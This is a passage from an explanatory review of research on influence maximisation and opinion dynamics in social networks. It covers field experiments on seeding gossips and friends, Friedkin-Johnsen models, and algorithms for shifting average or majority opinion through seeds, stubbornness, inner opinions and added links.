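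Villages with gossips as seeds produced 11.7 calls on average, compared with 8.1 for random seeds and 6.9 for elders. The gap between gossips and random seeds could be due to chance (p = 0.19), because most villages produced few calls and some produced dozens. Banerjee and colleagues also found that villages where at least one seed happened to be a nominated gossip made 65% more calls than villages where none was (p = 0.04). They had left out one village where a seed put up posters, because the message there no longer depended on word of mouth.

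Their second trial used a more consequential message, about vaccination. In 521 villages in Haryana, in northern India, six people per village received regular reminders about vaccination camps and a request to spread the word. With random seeds, an average of 18.1 children received at least one vaccine at each monthly camp. With gossips there were 4.9 more, an increase of 27%, although the paper's abstract gives 22%. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). In other villages, Banerjee and colleagues chose seeds whom residents said they trusted for advice, and these seeds did no better than gossips.

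The Haryana result is good evidence that gossips can increase vaccination, but not that they changed anyone's mind about vaccines, since parents who already wanted their children vaccinated may just have learned when the next camp was.

The people nominated as gossips tended to be central in their networks. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people can work out who is central by noticing whose news keeps reaching them, without knowing who is friends with whom. But position explained only part of the gossips' success in the phone trial. Being talkative or charismatic, which a map of the network would not show, may also have helped.

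### A few more seeds at random

A source could also choose seeds at random and spend the money it saves on more of them. In a draft of *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018) argued that a slightly larger set of random seeds can spread information further than the best possible smaller set. Akbarpour told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2018) that a source might do better "just ignoring the network altogether and seeding a few more people."

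We can see why by tossing the coin for every link in advance, as in the proof that reach has diminishing returns. If links run both ways, the successful ones might join 3,000 of 10,000 people into one large cluster and leave everyone else in tiny ones. One seed in the large cluster then activates all 3,000 members, and a second seed adds almost nobody, however well chosen. Each random seed has a 30% chance of landing in the large cluster, so the chance that at least one of x random seeds does is 1 − 0.7ˣ.

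| Random seeds | Expected number activated in the large cluster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 900 |
| 3 | 1,971 |
| 5 | 2,496 |
| 10 | 2,915 |

Ten random seeds come within 3% of what one perfectly placed seed achieves. If there is no large cluster, choosing seeds carefully may help in relative terms, but even the best few reach only a small part of the population. In the published version of the paper, Akbarpour and colleagues (2025) state explicitly that, in the independent cascade model, either a few more random seeds can beat the best ones or the best ones don't spread the message far. Watts and Dodds had found much the same in their threshold model, where either almost anyone could start a large cascade or nobody could.

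According to *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019), the result describes averages over random networks as they become very large, and holds only when cascades reach a substantial share of people. The number of extra seeds must also grow with the network, though it can do so very slowly. Banerjee and colleagues add that one exposure must be enough and that the spread must have no time limit, since information from a random seed on the edge of a cluster may take many steps to reach the rest of it. They argue that these conditions did not hold in the villages they studied. In their phone trial, using five seeds instead of three made no significant difference to the number of calls, but the number varied so much that this is weak evidence either way.

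Adding a seed costs little if that person only needs a text message, but training an extra farmer may cost more than finding the right one. The campaign itself can also make a map of the network out of date. Derksen and Souza (2025), in *Who Knows?*, gave a fifth of the students in Malawian boarding schools exclusive access to an online source of information. By the end of the experiment, those students had more links than the others, because other students had formed and kept friendships that gave them access to the source.

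Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, tested the trade-off between more seeds and better ones. They worked with 24,702 people in 176 isolated Honduran villages and gave some households a 22-month programme of health education. Following the trial's protocol, *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change*, they included one of eight different shares of each village's households, chosen either at random or by asking random villagers to name friends. When they chose the named friends, fewer households had to be seeded to reach a given level of uptake across the village. This method takes little effort because it doesn't require mapping the village's network.

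Airoldi and Christakis measured 117 outcomes in knowledge, attitudes and practices. Knowledge spread more readily than behaviour, and some effects reached friends of the participants' friends. The trial therefore comes closer than the other experiments to testing opinion change, but its participants received nearly two years of health education, far more than people get from a typical advert or political message.

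A source could combine the two approaches by asking random people to name friends and then seeding only the best-connected of those friends. In simulations from *Influence maximization under limited network information* (2022), this usually reached more people than seeding random friends or seeding the best-connected people in the original sample.

### What people think others think

The largest school experiment tried instead to change students' sense of what their peers considered normal. In *Changing climates of conflict*, Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016) mapped the social networks of 56 US schools. In each of a randomly chosen set of these schools, they selected between 20 and 32 students at random and encouraged them to take a public stand against conflict such as bullying. By chance, some of these groups included more "social referents", students to whom many others paid attention,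 so the researchers could estimate what difference such students made.

They reported that disciplinary cases of student conflict fell by 30% over a year compared with other schools, and fell more where the group had more social referents. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2018) lowered the figure to 25% in a *Correction*. They had originally divided an effect adjusted for background differences by an unadjusted comparison-group average, and the new figure adjusts both. They also noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant, so the fall could be due to chance. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), students in schools with the programme also reported talking more with friends about how to avoid conflict.

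The experiment also measured perceived norms, meaning what students thought their peers found acceptable, and social referents spread the view that conflict was less normal. This can happen without any change in what students privately think of conflict. EGAP's *Brief 05*, which describes an earlier school study by Paluck and Shepherd, explains that students may dislike harassment but do nothing to stop it, and others then mistake their silence for approval. If a few students whom others watch closely speak out, their classmates may discover that many people already agreed with them. In that case, in Friedkin-Johnsen terms, the seeds would have changed students' expressed opinions but not their inner opinions.

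## Choosing seeds to raise the average opinion, from 2013

In *Opinion maximization in social networks*, Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas (2013) chose seeds to change what people express without changing their inner opinions. The source gets a few people to express full support, and looks for those whose support will do most to raise everyone's expressed opinions.

Gionis and colleagues thought cascade models unsuitable for studying opinions, because people can be more or less in favour of something and, more importantly in their view, keep influencing one another until everyone's opinion has settled.

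They described this process as a game, following earlier work by Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren. Person i pays a cost for expressing something other than their inner opinion, and for disagreeing with their contacts:

c_i = (s_i − z_i)² + Σ_j w_ij (z_i − z_j)².

A person minimises their cost by expressing the weighted average from the version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model that gives their inner opinion a weight of 1. Once opinions settle this way, nobody can lower their own cost by changing their opinion alone, so the opinions form a Nash equilibrium. The game gives people a motive for averaging but adds no evidence that they do it.

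The source then chooses a set T of k people and holds their expressed opinions at 1 to maximise the total expressed opinion at equilibrium, g(T) = Σ z_i. Everyone outside T keeps averaging. The same seeds also maximise the average expressed opinion, because the number of people is fixed.

Holding someone's opinion at 1 is a strong intervention, because the seed stays at 1 however many contacts disagree. The effect disappears once the source stops holding it there. This describes a paid endorser, or an account the source runs, better than someone who has seen an advert. Gionis and colleagues justified this approach by arguing that expressed opinions are easier to change than inner ones and have a stronger effect on the network.

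### Walks that stop at a seed

Gionis and colleagues worked out what each seed contributes by using the random walks that link inner to expressed opinions. They gave each person a private copy that holds their inner opinion, joined to the person by a link of weight 1. A walk stops when it reaches a copy, and person i's expressed opinion is the average value at the points where walks from i stop. Walks also stop at seeds, which have a value of 1.

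In the high street example, A, B and C have inner opinions of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, and their expressed opinions add up to 1.2. If the campaign holds B's expressed opinion at 1, a walk from A is equally likely to go to A's copy, where the value is 0.2, or to B, where it is 1, so A's expressed opinion is 0.6. By the same reasoning, C's is 0.9, and the total rises to 2.5.

Adding a seed j makes no difference to walks that never reach j. Walks that do reach j used to carry on and end, on average, at a value of z_j, whereas now they stop at j with a value of 1. So

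gain from j = (1 − z_j) × Σ_i P(a walk from i reaches j),

where j's own walk counts as reaching j with probability 1. The first factor is how far j's expressed opinion can still rise, and the second is the expected number of walks that reach j.

| Person held at 1 | Room to rise | Walks that arrive | Gain | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.725 | 1.6 | 1.16 | 2.36 |
| B | 0.650 | 2.0 | 1.30 | 2.50 |
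| C | 0.425 | 1.6 | 0.68 | 1.88 |

B has less room to rise than A, but more walks arrive at B. C is in the same kind of position as A but adds much less, because C is already mostly in favour.

The best seed also depends on what the source can make people do. *Opinion Maximization in Social Trust Networks* (2020) considers a source that makes people completely stubborn, holding them at their own inner opinions instead of at 1. C then becomes the best choice, because holding C at 0.8 raises the total to 1.56, whereas holding A or B at 0.2 lowers it.

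### Why greedy selection works

The gain formula also shows why returns diminish. As the source adds seeds, j's expressed opinion can only rise, which leaves less room for improvement, and more walks stop at other seeds before reaching j. Since neither factor can grow, the gain from adding j can't grow either. For example, once the campaign holds B at 1, A's room to rise falls from 0.725 to 0.4. Walks from C now stop at B, so only A's own walk counts, and A's gain drops from 1.16 to 0.4.

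No gain is negative either, so the greedy algorithm has the same 63% guarantee as it does for reach. The guarantee applies to the increase in total opinion, which matters because the total doesn't start at zero. If the average were 0.5 at the start and 0.7 with the best possible seeds, a guarantee of 63% of the final total would only ensure an average of 0.44, which is below the starting average.

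Finding the very best seeds is NP-hard. Gionis and colleagues proved this using the vertex cover problem, which asks whether k people can include at least one end of every link in a network. It is NP-hard even when everyone has the same number of contacts, d. Suppose all inner opinions are 0 and all links have a weight of 1. If the k seeds cover every link, then everyone else has only seeds as contacts and expresses d/(d + 1). The total is

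k + (n − k) × d/(d + 1).

If the seeds miss a link, the two people it joins lower each other's opinions, which reduces the total. For example, in a ring of four people, seeds on opposite sides cover all four links and give a total of 3.33, while seeds next to each other miss one link and give a total of 3. A method that always found the best seeds could therefore also be used to solve vertex cover. (The paper's threshold leaves out the k seeds' own opinions, but this slip doesn't affect the argument.)

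The greedy algorithm runs in polynomial time but is still slow. To evaluate one candidate, Gionis and colleagues apply the averaging formula repeatedly until opinions settle, which took 50 to 100 rounds in their experiments. Each round takes time proportional to the number of links m, so choosing k seeds from n people takes time proportional to nmk times the number of rounds. On the largest network they studied, choosing the first seed alone would take about 45 trillion calculations. Skipping candidates whose earlier gains were too small sped up the search for reach, but it cannot speed up the choice of the first seed, because the algorithm has not yet calculated any gains.

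### Cheaper rules and their tests

Gionis and colleagues ran the greedy algorithm on small networks to see which people it picked. It tended to start with people who had many contacts and low inner opinions. It sometimes started with well-connected people who were already in favour, when many of their contacts were not. The researchers used these patterns to devise some faster rules for choosing seeds.

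One rule picks the person with the highest free degree, which is the number or total weight of their links to people who are not yet seeds. This avoids using two seeds on the same contacts. Another rule ranks people by how often a random walk visits them. At each step the walk has a 15% chance of restarting, and it is more likely to restart at people with low inner opinions. It therefore favours people who are well connected, opposed, or close to others who are opposed. In the high street example, the walk is at B 50% of the time, at A 29% and at C 21%. The greedy algorithm picks them in the same order.

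The first tests used three small networks: friendships among 34 members of a university karate club, characters who appear together in *Les Misérables*, and 62 dolphins that often associated with one another. Inner opinions were random numbers. The greedy algorithm did best, but free degree, the restarting walk and counting contacts came close. Choosing the people with the lowest opinions did worst, except with many seeds, when it slightly outperformed some of the other rules.

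Gionis and colleagues then imagined a campaign to promote data mining among researchers. They used two co-authorship networks, one of 45,329 authors from BibSonomy, a site for sharing publications, and one of 635,585 authors from DBLP, a computer science bibliography. They chose keywords such as "clustering" and "graph", and set each author's inner opinion to the share of those keywords that appeared in the tags or titles of the author's papers.

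On BibSonomy the restarting walk clearly did best, followed by free degree. On DBLP both did about as well as counting contacts. The best-connected DBLP authors also tended to have low scores, so all three rules picked much the same people. The comparison covers only the faster rules, so it doesn't show how far any of them fell short of the greedy algorithm.

These results provide little evidence about persuasion, because the tests used words in paper titles, rather than a survey, to estimate what researchers thought of data mining. A researcher who has never put "clustering" in a title does not necessarily oppose it. The tests also used co-authorship as a proxy for influence. They therefore compare selection rules under the assumption that the model and its inputs are correct. Theologis and colleagues, including Terzi, have since called it unrealistic to assume that a source knows all the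 model's parameters.

### Changing inner opinions instead

A source might try to change what people really think. In this version, which Gionis and colleagues also analysed, the source sets the seeds' inner opinions to 1, but their expressed opinions still respond to their contacts. Choosing B as the seed raises the total to 2.0, less than the 2.5 from holding B's expressed opinion at 1, because B's contacts pull it down to 0.75. Choosing A also gives 2.0, even though B is central, and choosing C gives 1.4.

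In each case the total expressed opinion equals the total inner opinion. To see why, write the averaging formula without its fraction, with d_i as the sum of i's link weights:

z_i + d_i z_i = s_i + Σ_j w_ij z_j.

Now add up these equations for everyone. If links run equally both ways, each person's expressed opinion appears on the right once for every link they have, multiplied by that link's weight. The link terms on the right therefore add up to Σ d_i z_i, which is also on the left. They cancel and leave

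Σ z_i = Σ s_i.

Because of this invariant, the source should change the inner opinions of the k people whose inner opinions are lowest, and it doesn't need to know the network's structure to find them. The invariant also means that new links cannot change the average. If A and C become friends, A's expressed opinion rises from 0.275 to 0.35 and C's falls from 0.575 to 0.5, but the total is still 1.2.

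In the high street example, the two averages no longer match if everyone is equally stubborn. Gionis and colleagues' conclusion that social connections do not affect the collective wisdom of the crowd is therefore too strong.

One-way links break the invariant too. Suppose two people with inner opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 have no contact, so their average expressed opinion is 0.5. If the first starts to follow the second, who doesn't follow back, the first person's expressed opinion rises to 0.5 and the average rises to 0.65.

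Holding someone's expressed opinion also changes the sum. If the campaign holds A at 1 and introduces A to C, the total rises from 2.36 to 2.5. Gionis and colleagues proved a more general rule for such cases. Across all links between a person who is free to move and a fixed value (an inner opinion or a seed's opinion), the differences between the person's opinion and the fixed value, multiplied by the links' weights, add up to zero. With B held at 1, A is 0.4 above their inner opinion and 0.4 below B, while C is 0.1 above and 0.1 below. Links between two people who are free to move don't appear in this sum, but they can still affect the total once there are seeds, because they change how far the seeds' contacts are from 1. With A held at 1, cutting the link between B and C would raise the total from 2.36 to 2.4.

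### Viral content that changes opinions

Neither version of the problem explains how the source changes its seeds' opinions. *A Viral Marketing-Based Model For Opinion Dynamics in Online Social Networks* (Tu and Neumann, 2022) combined the two lines of research by letting a cascade change people's inner opinions. Seeds share content, and each contact either ignores it or reacts to it, with a probability that depends on the link. Some of those who react also share it. Reacting raises a person's inner opinion once by a fixed amount, up to the maximum of 1. People also discuss the topic as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, so someone who never saw the content may still express a different opinion.

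Settled opinions depend only on the final inner opinions, whatever people expressed along the way, so Tu and Neumann could simulate the whole cascade first and calculate the opinions afterwards. They used two-way links and gave inner opinions a weight of 1, so the invariant applies and total expressed opinion rises by as much as total inner opinion. If everyone who reacts moves by the same amount, the source should choose the seeds that get the most people to react. This is almost the same problem as the one from 2003, and the same guarantee holds. The only difference is that people already close to 1 have less room to rise.

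In simulations on 14 networks of up to 92,117 people, seeds chosen for total opinion and seeds chosen for reach gave nearly identical results. With 0.5% of people as seeds, chosen seeds raised total opinion by 2.5% to 18.8%, while random seeds raised it by no more than 0.3%. Part of this advantage comes from how the simulations were set up. The chance that a person reacts to a given contact is one divided by their number of contacts, so someone with a single contact is certain to react. This favours seeds with many contacts who have few other contacts themselves.

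Tu and Neumann also simulated content that divides people. Anyone with an inner opinion of at least 0.5 moved up after reacting to it, and anyone below 0.5 moved down. Total opinion then rose by less than 0.5% even with the best seeds. Polarisation, measured as the sum of squared distances from the average, could rise by 7.6% to 59.6%, depending on the network. Much of this follows from the assumptions, because inner opinions were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of those who reacted moved up and half moved down. It is doubtful that real people recoil like this, since Takács and colleagues found no such shift in response to another person's opinion.

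### Averages and majorities

A source that wants to win a vote may care about the number of supporters rather than the average opinion. Suppose the town holds a referendum on the high street and everyone with an expressed opinion above 0.5 votes for the closure. At first, only C would vote for it. If the campaign changes C's inner opinion to 1, the average rises from 0.4 to 0.47, but A and B end up at 0.3 and 0.4 and still vote against. Changing A's inner opinion instead brings all three above 0.5.

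*How Effectively Can We Form Opinions?* (2014) included the problem of maximising the number of people whose opinions exceed a threshold. Saha, Ke and colleagues extended the idea in *Voting-based Opinion Maximization* (2022) to elections in which people hold a separate opinion of each candidate and vote for the one they rate highest.

They gave an example with four voters and two candidates, X and Y. Voters 1 and 2 influence voter 3, who influences voter 4. Voters 1 to 4 rate Y at 0.35, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.90. X's campaign can pick one seed, who then rates X at 1, and the vote takes place after one round of influence.

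| Seed | Ratings of X by voters 1 to 4 | Total | Votes for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40, 0.80, 0.60, 0.75 | 2.55 | 2 |
| Voter 1 | 1.00, 0.80, 0.75, 0.75 | 3.30 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 0.40, 1.00, 0.65, 0.75 | 2.80 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 0.40, 0.80, 1.00, 0.95 | 3.15 | 4 |
| Voter 4 | 0.40, 0.80, 0.60, 1.00 | 2.80 | 3 |

Seeding voter 1 raises the total most, but voter 1 already preferred X and voter 3 stays just short of switching, so the election remains a tie. Seeding voter 3 raises the total by less but wins every vote.

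The number of votes does not have diminishing returns, so the greedy algorithm loses its guarantee. For example, voter 2 adds no votes as the only seed, but when added after voter 1, it raises voter 3's rating of X to 0.80, just enough to overtake Y. Saha and colleagues worked around this with two simpler measures that do have diminishing returns, one a lower bound on the number of votes and the other an upper bound. They chose a set of seeds for each measure and a third by running the greedy algorithm on the votes themselves, then kept the set that won the most votes. Their guarantee is weaker when the bounds are far from the real count.

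They also gave the campaign a deadline, since an election can take place before opinions settle. The deadline affects the choice of seeds even when the goal is total opinion. In one comparison of sets of 100 seeds, the best set for a vote after five rounds shared only 42% of its members with the best set for a vote after 30 rounds.

Saha and colleagues tried their method on the 2022 presidential election of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. They simulated 63,910 researchers who preferred whichever candidate's papers were more similar to their own. Making 100 of them firm supporters of Joseph Konstan raised his share from 21.8% to 72.7%. About three-quarters of those who switched were about equally far from both candidates in the network, so the seeds mainly won over neutral voters.

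The result is striking for 100 seeds, but it doesn't show that anyone could have swung the real election. Similar research interests are weak evidence of how someone will vote, and the simulated rival did nothing in response. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that they, like Gionis and colleagues, assume a source can easily set a seed's opinion.

The comparisons between goals are more informative because they hold the model constant. On a network of 3.2 million Twitter users, seeding the people with the most links produced up to 70% of the total opinion that Saha and colleagues' method produced, but only half as many supporters. The greedy method from 2013 matched theirs on total opinion but did poorly on votes. The goals of reach and total opinion were more closely aligned. On another Twitter network, seeds chosen for total opinion reached over 80% as many people as seeds chosen for reach.

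Other researchers use the median, the opinion of the person in the middle when everyone lines up from most opposed to most in favour. Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring the Majority*, point out that moving the median past a threshold changes the majority, and that a few extreme opinions hardly affect the median. But the median is much harder to steer with any guarantee of success. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) analyses a manipulator who places a limited number of stooges in a network, and proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the highest possible median.

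## Changing stubbornness, inner opinions and links, 2018 to 2026

Instead of controlling what people express, a source could try to change how stubborn they are, what they think in private or whom they listen to, all of which also affect the average opinion in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. A campaign might get a lukewarm supporter to make a public pledge, so that friends find it harder to change the supporter's mind. It might persuade an opponent by argument, or introduce the opponent to people who already agree with the campaign.

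### Making people more or less stubborn

*Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion* (Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to treat stubbornness as something a source could set. It drew on psychological research showing that people differ in how easily they are persuaded, and that the right approach can change this. For example, someone who respects authority may become more open to persuasion on a topic when the arguments come from official sources.

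In the high street example, suppose the campaign makes C completely stubborn and removes all of A's and B's stubbornness. C keeps expressing 0.8. A now copies B, and B takes the mean of A and C, so opinions settle only when all three express 0.8. The average rises from 0.4 to 0.8, although nobody's inner opinion has changed. Chan, Liang and Sozio (2019), in *Revisiting Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion via Non-Convex Local Search*, point out that the problem is trivial for a source with this much control. It only has to make the person with the most favourable inner opinion completely stubborn and remove everyone else's stubbornness.

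Both teams therefore restricted stubbornness to a range. If the campaign can only choose values between 0.1 and 0.9, its best choice is 0.9 for C and 0.1 for the others, which gives an average of about 0.67.

Chan and colleagues proved a rule for finding such settings. Making someone more stubborn raises everyone's expressed opinion if that person's inner opinion is higher than their expressed one, and lowers everyone's if it is lower. This is because, in the random walks described earlier, a walk that reaches person i either stops there, at the value s_i, or moves on and may end somewhere else. Extra stubbornness makes more walks stop at i, which raises opinions only if s_i is higher than the values they would otherwise have ended at. The result of this comparison doesn't depend on i's current stubbornness, so the best setting for each person is always one end of the range.

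Abebe and colleagues claimed that convex optimisation can find the best settings in polynomial time when there is no limit on how many people the source can change. Convex optimisation is designed for convex problems, where a search can't get stuck at a false optimum. Chan and colleagues used a three-person network to show that this problem is not convex. But they also proved that a search still can't get stuck, because if no change to a single person improves the total, no combination of changes does either.

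The source can start with everyone at maximum stubbornness, then switch anyone whose inner opinion is below their expressed opinion to the minimum. Each switch raises everyone's expressed opinions, so nobody needs to be switched back. The search therefore ends after at most one switch per person, and the original claim of polynomial time still holds.

Abebe and colleagues also tested how far a source could shift the average expressed opinion by changing people's stubbornness. In a network of 379 scientists with random inner opinions averaging about 0.5, the source could lower the average expressed opinion to 0.05 or raise it to 0.84. Their flawed method may have missed the best settings, so the true range could be wider. However, these results assume that the source can set anyone's stubbornness anywhere from 0.001 to 1.

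### When the source can change only a few people

The problem becomes NP-hard once the source can change the stubbornness of only k people. The gain from adding a person also follows no regular pattern, as Abebe and colleagues showed with three people who all know one another. Person 1 has an inner opinion of 1, persons 2 and 3 have inner opinions of 0, and everyone's stubbornness is 0.1. The table shows how much total opinion rises when the source also changes person 3's stubbornness to 0.001.

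| People the source already controls | Gain from adding person 3 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.493 |
| Person 1 | 0.168 |
| Persons 1 and 2 | 0.191 |

(The paper gives 1.493 as the first gain, but that is the new total.) Once person 1 is immovable, person 3's opinion has already moved most of the way to 1, so there is less to gain. But if person 2 is also fully open, persons 2 and 3 reinforce each other's new opinions, and the gain rises again. The total is therefore neither submodular nor the opposite, supermodular, so the greedy algorithm's usual guarantee does not apply. Abebe and colleagues used the algorithm anyway, and it did better than two simpler rules in their tests.

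Changing people's stubbornness can shift a population's opinion far more than changing their inner opinions, but in some cases it has no effect. For example, a well-known person may privately support a cause yet give way to everyone around them, while their many followers are mildly opposed and easily led. If the source makes this person firm, nearly the whole population moves towards 1, whereas changing one follower's inner opinion adds only about 1 to the total. If everyone's inner opinion is 0, however, changing stubbornness does nothing, because it can only give more weight to opinions people already hold. The average can therefore never rise above the most favourable inner opinion.

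A source probably could not lower people's stubbornness on purpose. In the model, a less stubborn person gives more weight to whatever their contacts express, whether or not it favours the source. The techniques that Abebe and colleagues cite make people more receptive to a particular message, which is closer to changing their inner opinions than to lowering their stubbornness. Raising stubbornness looks more feasible, because commitment is one of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion, and a campaign can ask its supporters for a pledge.

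### Inner opinions when influence is unequal

If links run both ways and everyone's inner opinion has a weight of 1, everyone has the same influence. A source that can change inner opinions should then pick the people most opposed to it. Online, many people follow others who don't follow them back, so influence is unequal.

Suppose B writes the town's newsletter, which A and C read, but B ignores their opinions. B then expresses 0.2, A expresses 0.2 and C expresses 0.5, an average of 0.3. B's inner opinion accounts for all of B's expressed opinion and half of each reader's, so B's influence q is (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 2/3. Changing person i's inner opinion to 1 raises the average by q_i(1 − s_i).

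| Person changed | Influence, q | Room to rise | Gain in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| B | 2/3 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

With two-way links, A and B would each have added 0.27.

In *Opinion Optimization in Directed Social Networks*, Sun and Zhang (2023) proved that the best k people are the k with the largest gains. They studied a source that wants to lower the average opinion, so the gain from person i is q_i s_i. Changing one person's inner opinion does not alter anyone's influence, so the total gain is the sum of the individual gains. Calculating q is difficult because the exact method inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every person. Doubling the population makes this take about eight times as long. On Sun and Zhang's computer, the method worked for 23,370 people but not for 62,586.

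### Calculating influence for millions of people

Sun and Zhang therefore estimated influence by sampling. Their algorithm starts a random walk from each person in turn, and each walk stops or moves on as before. The algorithm removes any loops from the walk's path and assigns everyone left on the path to the person where the walk stopped. A later walk ends as soon as it reaches someone already assigned, and everyone on its path gets the same assignment. At the end of the round, the share of the population assigned to a person is an estimate of that person's q.

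The algorithm then averages the estimates from many rounds. Reusing earlier paths keeps each round short, and the number of rounds needed to estimate q to a given accuracy does not depend on network size. On the eight networks small enough to check, the average opinion achieved with sampled choices was within 0.14% of the best possible.

Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Opinion Maximization in Social Networks by Modifying Internal Opinions*, found a way to identify the best k people exactly without calculating everyone's influence exactly. Each person starts with one unit of influence, keeps a share equal to their stubbornness, and passes the rest to the people they listen to. In the newsletter example, A and C each keep half and pass half to B. B listens to nobody, so B keeps a whole unit plus the two halves. A, B and C therefore keep 1/2, 2 and 1/2, and dividing these amounts by three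 gives the q values in the table.

In a larger network, influence keeps circulating, so the algorithm stops passing it on once everyone's leftovers are small. The amount a person has kept is then a lower limit on their influence, and the leftovers determine an upper limit. These limits show that some people must be among the best k and that most cannot be. The algorithm calculates further only for those still in doubt, though it may never finish if two people are tied for kth place.

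*Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sped up the sampling by starting walks from 10,000 randomly chosen people instead of from everyone. The method requires two-way links. With such links, the choice is trivial unless the source values some people's opinions more than others', as a party might value swing voters' opinions.

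| Method | Largest network | Time | Processor threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Zhang, 500 rounds | 23.9 million | 559 seconds | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, exact | 58.7 million | 157 to 1,712 seconds | 1 |
| Sun and colleagues, 1,000 rounds | 41.7 million | 34 seconds | 8 |
| Chan and colleagues, stubbornness with no budget | 65.6 million | about 50 hours | 24 |

The computers and problems differ, so the times are only roughly comparable. Sun and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the 2023 method on the same network of 41.7 million Twitter users, with the same number of rounds and threads. It took 625 seconds. Wang and colleagues' longest time comes from a test in which most people were not very stubborn, so influence circulated for longer before anyone kept it.

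Computing power is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, but persuading people still is. These methods for changing inner opinions assume that the source can move anyone it chooses all the way to 0 or 1, and that this is equally easy wherever the person starts. Among the field experiments, the Honduran health programme came closest to such an intervention, and it took 22 months. The source would also need to know people's inner opinions and stubbornness, which the researchers generated at random for most of their tests.

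*Opinion Maximization in Social Trust Networks* (2020) more realistically assumes that the source's cost depends on how far it moves people's opinions rather than how many people it moves. Starting opinions then no longer affect whom the source should target first. It should spend its budget on the most influential person until that person's opinion reaches the end of the scale, then move on to the next most influential.

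### Networks with distrust

The same paper considers people who react against those they distrust. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and a link has a negative weight if it represents distrust:

z_i = (s_i + Σ_j w_ij z_j) / (1 + Σ_j |w_ij|).

People therefore average their inner opinion with the opinions of those they trust and the opposite of the opinions of those they distrust.

Suppose three people distrust a politician who listens to nobody, and they have no other contacts. If a campaign raises the politician's inner opinion by 1, the politician's expressed opinion rises by 1, but the expressed opinion of each of the other three falls by 0.5. The total of the four expressed opinions falls by 0.5, so the campaign would do better to turn the politician against its cause. In general, it should rank people by the size of their influence, whether positive or negative, and push the inner opinions of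 those with negative influence towards −1.

In simulations on four networks, this method raised total opinion 2.5 to more than 10 times as much as persuading the most trusted people did. A trusted person who listens to many others mostly passes on those others' opinions, so persuading that person has less effect.

The advice is risky, though, because it works only if people shift their opinions away from those of people they distrust, which Takács and colleagues did not observe. If the three people merely ignore the politician, the campaign will have created an opponent without gaining anything.

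### Adding links to move the median

A source can also change who hears whom, so that people's new contacts persuade them. This cannot change the average opinion when links are two-way and have the standard weights, but it can when links are one-way or everyone is equally stubborn. Biondi and colleagues assumed both one-way links and equal stubbornness. Their paper has "rewiring" in its title, but they only added links. They aimed to move the median opinion past 0.5 and so change the majority.

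In their model, people give equal weight to everyone they follow, so following someone new reduces the weight they give to the others. Suppose everyone in the high street example has a stubbornness of 0.2. If A starts following C as well as B, the median rises from 0.33 to 0.37.

Finding the best links to add is NP-hard, even if everyone is equally stubborn and all inner opinions are either 0 or 1. One of Biondi and colleagues' shortcuts gives each possible link a score:

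score = e^(−10|z_i − 0.5|) × (z_j − b_i),

where i is the person who would do the following, j is the person they would follow, and b_i is the average opinion that i sees at present. If j's opinion is lower than b_i, the score is zero. The first factor favours people close to the threshold, since moving them is most likely to change the majority. For example, someone at 0.48 who sees an average of 0.4 gets a score of 0.41 for following a person at 0.9. Someone at 0.2 who sees an average of 0.2 gets only 0.03, although the new link would change what they see by more.

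Biondi and colleagues also tried giving every possible link a fractional strength. They adjusted the strengths step by step to raise a smoothed version of the median, then added the strongest links. They tested their methods on three networks, estimating inner opinions from users' behaviour or blogs' political leanings.

| Network | Members | Existing links | Extra links that changed the majority | Extra links per member |
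|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 553 | 17,938 | 5% | 1.6 |
| Political blogs | 1,224 | 19,184 | about 11% | 1.7 |
| Twitter | 548 | 7,276 | 27% | 3.6 |

On the blogs, no method that changed people's stubbornness reached the target. Biondi and colleagues think this is because the blogs linked mostly to their own side, so making individuals more or less stubborn had little effect on the other side, while new links connected the two directly. On Reddit and Twitter, whether changing stubbornness or adding links took less effort depended on how much effort they assumed it takes to influence someone with many followers.

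These results assume a stubbornness of 0.2 for everyone. When the researchers made central Twitter users more open to influence than others, no set of added links reached the target. Users who favoured the target opinion tended to be central, so this change made them easier to influence and having others follow them less useful.

The tests also assume that users accept every suggested link and give each new contact as much attention as their existing ones. Even when a platform changes what people see, their opinions may not change, as in the Facebook and Instagram experiments.

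### Who could use these levers

Platforms are best placed to change links, because they already suggest accounts to follow and can see who follows whom. They could favour one side in their suggestions without arguing for it or revealing an opinion of their own. They could also show people fewer of their contacts' posts on a topic, which in the model would have much the same effect as making those people more stubborn.

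An outside campaign cannot rearrange other people's links. It can create accounts or pay to promote them, but people still have to choose to follow them. More realistically, it can argue for its position and ask existing supporters to commit to it publicly.

A government can campaign in the same ways on a larger scale, for example through schools or public broadcasters. It may also be able to order a platform to block accounts, which removes links. To make a platform recommend particular accounts, it would need the platform's cooperation or legal power over it. Biondi and colleagues suggest that auditors could also use their methods to identify the networks most exposed to this kind of steering.

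## Competing sources: how rivals split a population, 2007 to 2026

A campaign to close a high street will usually face a campaign to keep it open. Most of the methods described so far ignore the opponent or assume that it does not respond. Once a rival is active, the value of persuading someone depends on how the rival has already influenced that person and the people around them.

### When the first message wins

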